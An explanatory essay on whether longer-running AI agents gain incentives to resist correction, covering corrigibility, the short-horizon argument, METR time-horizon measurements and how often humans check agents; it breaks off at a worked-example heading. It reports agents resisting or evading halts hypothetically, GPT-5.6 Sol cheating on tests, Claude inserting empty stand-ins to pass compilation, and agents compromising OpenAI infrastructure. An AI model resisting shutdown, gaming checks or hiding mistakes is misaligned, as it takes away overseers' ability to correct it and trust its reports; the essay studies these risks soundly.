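# Longer autonomous tasks and AI agents' incentives to resist correction

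## What correction means and why an agent's time horizon matters

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses what to do next and does it with software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model reads its instructions and the record of its work so far, issues a command, reads the result and issues another, until it judges the job finished or someone stops it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs this process itself, and calls a system a "workflow" if programmers set the steps in advance.

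People who run agents sometimes need to stop them or change what they are doing. One reason to expect little trouble is that most agents have worked on short jobs, where they have little to gain from resisting. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that some agents now work for hours without a human. Whether the same reasoning applies to them depends on what exactly has to be short.

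Suppose a company asks an agent to move ten years of billing records from an old database to a new one and rewrite the code that depends on them. A skilled engineer would need about two working weeks, or 80 hours. The agent starts on Monday morning and, if all goes well, finishes on Thursday morning, after spending much of that time waiting for records to copy.

The agent acquired its habits before the company used it, partly through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program acts and receives a numerical score (the reward), and the training software then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity that the score covers. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) divide each episode into a fixed number of timesteps, and at each one the agent takes one action and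 receives an observation and a reward. An episode might be one game for a chess program or one exercise for a coding agent, from the instructions to the final run of the tests. Carlsmith (2023) warns in *Scheming AIs* that such natural-looking units can mislead, because the length of an episode depends on how far into the future an action's consequences can occur and still influence the adjustments. If the score on a later exercise also reinforces or discourages choices made in an earlier one, the real episode is longer than one exercise.

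### Correction, corrigibility and resistance

Correction is any authorised human act that stops, redirects, restricts, retrains or resets an agent. An engineer might halt the migration, tell the agent to leave one customer's records alone, withdraw its permission to delete tables, or wipe its notes so it starts afresh. The developer might retrain the underlying model a month later.

An agent that ignores a stranger's email telling it to drop the job has not resisted correction, because the stranger had no authority over it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) includes this limit in its definition by referring to "authorized parties". It is often unclear who those parties are. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI agents with escalators, chemical plants and railways, where law has had to decide who may stop a running system and on what evidence. Of the forty AI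 governance instruments it surveys, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how a stop should work. In the migration, the company, its cloud provider and the model's developer could each halt some part of the work, and a halt by one might leave another part running.

Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction without obstructing, evading or manipulating it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, introduced the term to the field. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists the conditions that have become standard. The agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes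 the press, builds the same property into any new agent it creates, and otherwise pursues its goal. It must not cause the press because an agent that provokes its own shutdown also takes the decision away from people. The same paper reports that Carey and Everitt added two requirements in 2023. The agent must keep people well enough informed to know when a shutdown would help, and the shutdown itself must do no harm.

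Corrigibility is a weaker requirement than having good values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents it as a way to avoid specifying everything humans care about, because the system only has to stay open to correction if it goes astray. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* uses a still narrower requirement. A "shutdownable" agent shuts down when people want it to, but it need not repair a broken shutdown button or let anyone modify its design.

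Resistance is behaviour that prevents, delays or defeats a correction, whether or not the agent has a lasting motive for it. An agent can object without resisting. If it replies that halting now would leave half the invoices in each database, and then halts, it has accepted the correction. If it finishes the batch first without permission, it has resisted mildly, because it delayed the correction. The engineer can avoid this problem by authorising it to finish the batch. An agent that restarts the copying because it mistook the engineer's halt for a crash has also resisted, although it did not intend to.

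### The instrumental argument

An agent cannot finish its job once it is switched off, so most goals give it some reason to avoid being switched off. They also give it some reason to keep its tools, its permissions and the goal itself. Thornley traces the argument to Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) and repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) points out that a chess program with no purpose except winning would still have a reason to stay on during the game, so the argument does not depend on a survival instinct.

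A reason to resist correction can be weak or outweighed by other reasons, and Chin says explicitly that the argument does not predict resistance from every AI system. For some goals, a request to stop is useful information. In the off-switch game, a mathematical model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an agent tries to serve a human's interests without being sure what they are. It accepts shutdown because the request is evidence that shutting down is best. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the agent must already be trying to serve the human, and how to build such an agent remains an open problem. Whether or not software really has goals or reasons, Thornley uses these words as shorthand for an agent behaving as if it wanted something, and the discussion below requires only that meaning.

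### The short-horizon argument

The chess program's reason to stay on runs out when the game does. The short-horizon argument generalises from this:

1. An agent's concern ends when its task or episode ends.
2. Resisting correction costs time and risk now and pays only later.
3. Over a short span, the gain is therefore smaller than the cost.
4. Deployed agents are, and will stay, of this kind.

So deployed agents will not resist correction.

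Cohen and colleagues come close to a formal proof of part of this, for an imaginary agent that they call BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and when the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends. If an episode *i* has *m* timesteps, numbered from 0, then at timestep *j* the agent acts so as to maximise the expected value of

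*r*(*i*, *j*) + *r*(*i*, *j*+1) + … + *r*(*i*, *m*−1),

which is the reward still to come in that episode. Rewards from episode *i*+1 do not appear in the sum. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then every reward in the sum has already arrived. Power outside the room therefore adds nothing to the quantity that BoMAI maximises. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), adds a condition: the agent must also believe that outside power is useless to it, since a mistaken picture of the world could give it the wrong incentive.

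BoMAI's indifference depends on the sealed room as much as on the short horizon, and the migration agent has no sealed room. It has a network connection from the start, so a step it takes outside the database on Monday could benefit it by Wednesday, while the job is still running. For such an agent, whether the third premise is true depends on the size of the gains and losses, so it may be true for a ten-minute job but not for a three-day one.

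An agent's incentive to resist correction also depends on when the correction comes. If the agent cares about nothing after its job ends on Thursday, it has no reason to prevent retraining on Friday. But a halt on Tuesday would stop it from finishing the migration, the one thing it is working towards. Carlsmith similarly argues that models whose goals stop at the end of the episode may still hide misbehaviour if discovery would get them shut down midway. When episodes are long, the result can look much like long-range scheming. For corrections in the middle of a job, then, the short-horizon argument works only if the agent values the remaining work less than the effort of protecting it. This is harder to show for patient agents, which on Thornley's analysis will sacrifice more now to control a shutdown button later.

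The short-horizon argument concerns an agent's motive to resist correction. An agent that is unable to resist is reassuring for a separate reason. Thornley's example of such an agent is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which almost certainly does not know that people could switch it off and could not prevent them if it did. People can therefore stop MuZero whatever its goals are. An agent with a command line and a company's passwords may be able to interfere, so its goals matter. According to the short-horizon argument, such an agent has too little to gain from resisting.

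For the same reason, the conclusion is stronger than the premises support. At most, they rule out resistance that an agent chooses because it benefits from resisting. They do not rule out the mistaken restart, or an agent that has learned to push through obstacles and treats human intervention as another obstacle. Chin sees the second danger as coming from the same persistence that makes an agent useful, since an agent that gives up at every setback is no good for a long project.

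### Five lengths that "horizon" can mean

The premises don't specify what the short span measures. It could be any of at least five lengths, several of which people loosely call the "horizon". The table's entries for the migration are assumptions, chosen to make the lengths easy to distinguish.

| Length | What it measures | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% | 80 hours, if the agent would finish about half of all jobs of this size |
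| Run length | The clock time for which a deployed agent works on one job | Three days |
| Oversight interval | The time between two points at which a human looks at the work and can change it | One day, if an engineer reviews progress every morning |
| Training horizon | The length of the episode over which training rewards the agent | Two hours, if the developer used two-hour exercises |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead outcomes affect the agent's present choices | Unknown |

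The task horizon is the figure that appears most often in public discussion, and it is easy to misread. It measures the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. METR, the research organisation that publishes these measurements, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the number is not how long an agent can act on its own. A faster network might cut the migration from three days to one without making the job any easier. A better model can have a longer task horizon but a shorter run, because it finishes the same work sooner. Conversely, an agent that solves a thousand separate one-hour problems in a row may run for weeks, but METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

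Since the task horizon measures ability, it doesn't directly affect what an agent could gain by resisting. It matters to the fourth premise, that deployed agents will stay short-horizon, because companies assign bigger jobs once agents can finish them. Run length matters to the third premise. If an agent's concern lasts only as long as its job, the run length determines how much time remains for resistance to benefit the agent. On Tuesday, the migration agent has two days left.

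The company sets the oversight interval and can change it without changing the model. If an engineer approves every command, the interval is a few minutes, and if the engineer looks only at the finished product, it is three days. The interval affects the second premise, which concerns what an agent loses or risks by resisting. An agent that tampers with its permissions while an engineer is watching is likely to lose them at once, but if the next review is days away, nobody may notice until then. Fewer reviews also mean fewer corrections to resist, so a longer interval does not only increase the danger. A review shortens the interval only if the reviewer can still act on it, so reading a log after the old database is gone does not count.

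The developer set the training horizon before the company signed up, and the agent's training exercises still last two hours even when a customer gives it a three-day job. The developer could also move to week-long exercises while customers kept giving the agent ten-minute jobs. The training horizon is evidence for the first premise, that an agent's concern ends with its task or episode, because two-hour exercises put no direct pressure on the agent to care about what happens after two hours. But a task and an episode can differ. The migration is a three-day task, and it is not an episode unless the developer later trains on it. An agent whose concern lasted exactly as long as its training episodes would stop caring about Thursday's result by mid-morning on Monday, and would presumably fail to do the job the company hired it for.

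The first premise concerns only the planning horizon, which no one sets directly. Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. Training might give it the goal of collecting as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or over all time, since either goal could score well within the window. Behaviour on the job is ambiguous in the same way. If the migration agent leaves careful comments for next year's maintainers, it may be planning that far ahead, or graders may have rewarded tidy comments immediately. The planning horizon can also be much shorter than the run. An agent could work for all three days while planning only as far as the next test at each step.

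## How the length of tasks AI agents complete is measured

The fourth premise of the short-horizon argument depends partly on agents continuing to get short tasks. The main public evidence on how long a task they can finish comes from METR, which has estimated task horizons, or "time horizons", for language models released since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method.

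### Timing people and running agents

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For times of one hour and four hours, this is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow attempt counts for less. If METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

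The people METR hires start each task without knowing its context, as a freelancer or new employee would. An engineer who already knew the company's billing database might finish the migration in much less than two weeks. METR therefore thinks the times it records are probably longer than an expert in the job would need.

METR builds the agent by connecting the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, repeatedly runs its commands and returns the results. It then starts six independent runs of each task. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original procedure.) A program scores the result. Other software and then human reviewers look for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets a passing score without properly doing the work.

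METR then fits a logistic curve to the human times and the passes and failures for all the tasks. This S-shaped curve falls from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones. It uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives an 80% chance.

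Length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent, so an agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A worked example

On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Two points are enough to draw a logistic curve. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope, the predicted chance of success is

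*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* × log₂(*t*/*h*))).

When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. For the chance to be 80% at 27 minutes, *b* × log₂(*t*/*h*) must equal −1.39, minus the natural logarithm of 4. The 50% horizon of 289 minutes is 10.7 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings, so *b* is 1.39 divided by 3.4, or about 0.41 per doubling. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about two thirds.

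A 16-hour task is 1.7 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so its predicted success rate is about one third.

This calculation is only an illustration, because METR fits its curve to the results on all the tasks, while a curve through two published points doesn't show how uncertain both points are. The Decoder reports an upper limit of more than 20 hours for the 50% horizon, which METR considers likely noise. The slope helps explain why the range is so wide. If Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 55% of 289-minute tasks instead of 50%, the same slope would put its 50% horizon about 40% higher, at nearly seven hours.

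The curve is still less reliable at its ends. It predicts a success rate of about 16% on the 80-hour migration, although the original tasks went up to only 16 hours. It also puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time may also be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. He found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The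 task length at which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time is near the upper end of the 2 to 30 minute range, so a slightly different success rate could change it a lot.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

All but the last entry in the series below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from The Decoder's reporting, as cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

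| Model | Release | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

These values can change after publication. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a statistical fit from taking extreme values when data are scarce. The correction lowered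 recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, according to METR's (2026) post on its modelling assumptions.

People quote three different doubling times for the series, and the difference lies mostly in which models they include.

The seven-month figure comes from the original paper and covers models from 2019 to early 2025. On the larger set of tasks, the full series gives 196 days, or about six and a half months. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date.

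The four-month figure describes more recent models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) raised it as a possibility for 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, split the data by year and got a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days (close to four and a half months) for 2025 up to August. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, put the growth since its publication at about sixfold in nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months.

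The fastest figure, 89 days, is METR's own estimate for models since 2024 on the larger set of tasks. It predates the March correction, but a 20% cut would lengthen the doubling time by only a few days, because it is about a third of one doubling spread over two years of growth. The choice of starting date affects the estimate far more. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year with a seven-month doubling time, eightfold with a four-month one, and about seventeenfold with an 89-day one.

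Fithian's result complicates all three. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40 in 21 months, mostly across the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. That tenfold rise was therefore probably easier than it looks on the chart, and the later rise from 40 minutes to several hours was a bigger achievement.

It is harder to tell whether growth has sped up in 2026. Lee points out that the jump to Claude Opus 4.6 could be a statistical artefact, but another measure provides some evidence of acceleration. According to a METR report of 5 November 2026, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The report covered only Anthropic and used the company's version of an index built from benchmark scores.

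### Too few long tasks

To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. If an agent solved everything, METR couldn't tell where its success rate drops, and its horizon could be 20 hours or 2,000. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the upper end of its range was 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein stressing how noisy the measurement is.

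Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those. Metavert reports that only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. METR (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report, and since May its chart has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. More long tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. Having two people each attempt fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and some of the attempts would fail.

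GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June, caused a different problem. It cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR's estimate depended on what to do with those runs:

- METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours.
- Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours.
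- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World.

The top of that last interval is more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, leaving the runs out removed data from some of the most informative tasks, so that choice wasn't neutral. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, which is a reason to read it carefully, although the record rate of cheating it reports is unflattering to the company.

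*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. Its full title includes the claim that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks allow longer time horizons to be measured, but the times people would need for them are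 estimates, and any error in those estimates also makes the measured horizon wrong.

(Newsroom America also attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot. The original paper's main estimate was seven months.)

### Test tasks and real jobs

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* mainly criticizes them as unrealistic, and much of its evidence comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program must be able to score every answer. No other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. The database migration differs in almost every respect. Other teams keep adding invoices while the agent works, and a deleted table may be gone for good. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when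 METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents working on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures suggest that the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research work was only two or three hours in October, while METR's estimates for the best models had been above ten hours since February. The success rate also varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

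In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at the 80% success level grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

The two kinds of data measure task length differently, which probably explains part of the gap. OpenAI estimates the human work involved, and its researchers know their own systems well. METR times people who are new to the task, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could take one of METR's contractors much longer. But this doesn't explain slower growth, and the sharp drop when METR judged work as a whole is consistent with Naam's criticism. For a job like the migration, METR's figures are better treated as an upper estimate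 of what an agent can finish reliably.

### Longer tasks and the short-horizon argument

Even so, the trend gives reason to doubt that agents' limited ability will keep their jobs short. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to the migration's 80 hours takes about 2.7 doublings. Agents would reach 80 hours in October 2026 if the length doubles every 89 days, in January 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in September 2027 if it doubles every seven months. The dispute over doubling times therefore moves the date by less than a year. Uncertainty in the starting value alone could also shift these dates by many months, and messy real work would make them later.

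The series provides much less evidence about the other premises, because a task horizon doesn't show how long an agent runs, how far ahead it plans or what it cares about. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is ambiguous, since the model may have been pursuing a passing score as a goal or repeating a shortcut that earned reward in training.

So the fourth premise can hold for longer tasks only if an agent can finish an 80-hour job while caring about just a small part of it at a time.

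## How long agents run in practice and why customers want fewer interruptions

The best agents can finish tasks that take a person many hours, but people mostly use agents in short bursts. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code, its coding agent, by timing each "turn", which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and that had barely changed in the months before Anthropic published the study in February 2026.

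In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool more and given it bigger jobs. The threshold then fell slightly, which Anthropic guesses was partly because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to office work.

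A run may be much longer than a turn, since one job can take many turns, and the oversight interval may be much shorter, since a user watching the screen can step in at any moment. The median turn length can also mislead because it gives every turn equal weight, regardless of duration. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and a single 45-minute turn takes up as much of that time as sixty turns of median length.

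### How users supervise

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switch to fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for problems. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks that need more help.

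Fewer approvals don't always mean less oversight, because an approval given without thinking is not much of a check. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that many people were clicking yes mostly without thinking before Auto Mode. In this much-requested setting, software screens the agent's commands and asks a human only about dangerous ones.

Agents also affect how often people check their work. Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on its hardest tasks as on its simplest ones, and on hard tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that the most common reason for these stops was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% were to request approval. If a new model asked fewer questions, its users would check its work less often without having decided to.

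Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic found some sign of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

### Runs of hours and days

Individual developers have reported much longer runs. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which Claude Code agents added 11 features to his iPhone app in 14.6 hours, one feature at a time. A manager agent approved each plan, and two other models reviewed each change. The model was working for only 26% of the night, or just under four hours. Much of the rest was spent on tasks such as builds and tests. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*,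 by rulestack, describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours with 22 long-lived helper agents. Both are self-reports, and neither shows how common such runs are.

The best-documented long project is the port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and its creator, Sumner, thought a small team would need a year to rewrite them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days in May 2026 using about 50 Claude Code workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. He supervised them himself. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used one of its unreleased models, so he isn't a neutral source, but he is frank about what went wrong.

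The 11-day project was divided into smaller jobs for separate copies of Claude. Each workflow was a loop that took the next item from a list, such as a file to translate or a group of compiler errors to fix. One copy did the work, at least two others looked for bugs, and another applied their suggestions. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it. The overall plan was in Sumner's head, the loops and a few shared documents.

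So agents that each handle a small part can complete a very large job, and the fourth premise of the short-horizon argument could hold even for projects that last for days. But the Bun port was unusually easy to divide. The old code showed what each new file should do, and a test suite with a million assertions could catch many mistakes. The billing migration would be harder to divide because its records keep changing.

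Sumner also checked the work far more often than you might guess from the length of the project. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began running version-control commands that interfered with one another's work, and he had the instructions changed. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude put empty stand-ins in place of functions that failed to compile. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the problem stopped within hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation stage ran for about two days. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and having the loops edited when he found problems.

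### Delegated work inside the laboratories

AI companies delegate more of their own work to AI than most customers do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced new measures of how much of the company's research AI performs and how people oversee it. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic said Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area it measured.

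Anthropic chose the measure behind these self-reported figures, and a Claude-based agent classified the roughly 15,000 tasks they are based on, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Outside checks have been hard to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

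About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Software screens every action before the agent carries it out. Mint reports that this software blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month. A second system later reviews the agents' trajectories, the full records of their messages, actions and observations. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human, which is about one a week for every 600 agents running at a given moment. The engineers who start the agents presumably look at some of their work too.

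OpenAI measures delegation in hours, and by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, researchers who did nothing but supervise could give each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of attention.

### What a check costs

Human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Developers therefore have a reason to build agents that need less human attention. For example, Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes an engineer's efforts to get Claude to build complete applications without human intervention.

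Suppose a job takes an agent 40 hours of running time. A company that checks every hour makes 40 checks, while one that checks every eight hours makes five. If the agent waits 20 minutes each time for someone to read the log and decide whether it should continue, the hourly checks add more than 13 hours to the job and the eight-hourly checks add less than two. Hourly checks also mean that someone has to stay up all night or the agent has to sit idle until morning.

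Longer intervals between checks also let mistakes go unnoticed for longer. If mistakes happen at random moments and the next check always catches them, the agent works for half an interval, on average, after each mistake. The table assumes that the agent has to redo that work, and shows the expected time lost on the 40-hour job to the nearest five minutes.

| Time between checks | Number of checks | Time lost to checks | Rework if a mistake happens every 24 hours on average | Rework if a mistake happens every 96 hours on average |
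|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 13 h 20 min | 50 min | 10 min |
| 4 hours | 10 | 3 h 20 min | 3 h 20 min | 50 min |
| 8 hours | 5 | 1 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min | 1 h 40 min |

With a mistake every 24 hours, four-hour intervals are the cheapest. With a mistake every 96 hours, eight-hour intervals are. In general, if a check takes *C* hours, mistakes happen every *M* hours on average and the interval is *I*, then each hour of work costs

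*C*/*I* + *I*/(2*M*)

in delays and rework. This is smallest when *I* = √(2*CM*). An agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes is therefore worth leaving alone for twice as long. Companies would lengthen the interval as agents improved even if they cared about oversight exactly as much as before.

The calculation leaves out damage that more work can't repair, such as the loss of customers' records, and any harm to people outside the company. A buyer who ignores these harms will check too rarely. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions customers' agents took through its models were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions during a long run would take about eight that nobody could undo. The calculation also assumes that a check always reveals a mistake, which would be false if the agent hid the mistake.

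### Stopping late in a run

Long runs can also make the operator reluctant to correct the agent. Imagine that two hours into the 40-hour job, an engineer sees a log entry and estimates a 10% chance that the agent is corrupting records. Repairing them would take 100 hours, so stopping the agent now saves an expected 10 hours. If stopping means starting over, there is a 90% chance of wasting two hours of good work. That is an expected loss of only 1.8 hours, so the engineer should stop the agent.

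If the same warning appears at hour 36, stopping for a false alarm wastes 36 hours of work instead of two, and the expected loss is 32.4 hours. On these numbers, the engineer should let the agent continue, even though the evidence and the possible damage haven't changed. This reluctance to stop is rational as long as the work would really have to be redone. People may also hesitate to abandon a run because they have already put so much into it.

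An agent near the end of a long job may have little need to resist correction, because the operator already has a reason to let it finish. If the agent objects that stopping would waste a day and a half of work, it may well be right, which makes an honest objection hard to distinguish from a manipulative one.

Agents that save their work along the way lose much less of it when someone stops them to make a correction. The Bun agents saved changes 6,502 times in 11 days, or about once every two and a half minutes on average. Sumner could change a workflow's instructions and resume it without starting over. Frequent saving helps less when all the later work depends on an early mistake. If the migration agent misread the format of the invoice dates on Monday, a copy saved on Wednesday contains the same error.

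### Evidence against a simple trend

People still intervene often in longer jobs. OpenAI reports that over six months in 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Without those interventions, customers might lose many of the successes.

By contrast, Anthropic found that its own staff intervened less often over time, though interventions were still not rare. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

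The benefits of delegation are also uneven. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day, while the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. The company warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures suggest, because other bottlenecks remain. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal share of its agents' output. If people have to do that planning, agents will still have to wait for them, no matter how long the agents can work alone.

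Safety concerns have also interrupted the trend. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

In August, OpenAI moved work on Astra, its most capable model, into higher-security environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

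## When resisting correction pays: the effect of the planning horizon

In the short-horizon argument, resisting correction has an immediate downside (the second premise), and the gain over a short span is too small to outweigh it (the third). Whether the gain outweighs the downside depends on how much work the agent has left, what it values about that work and how far ahead it looks.

### A worked example

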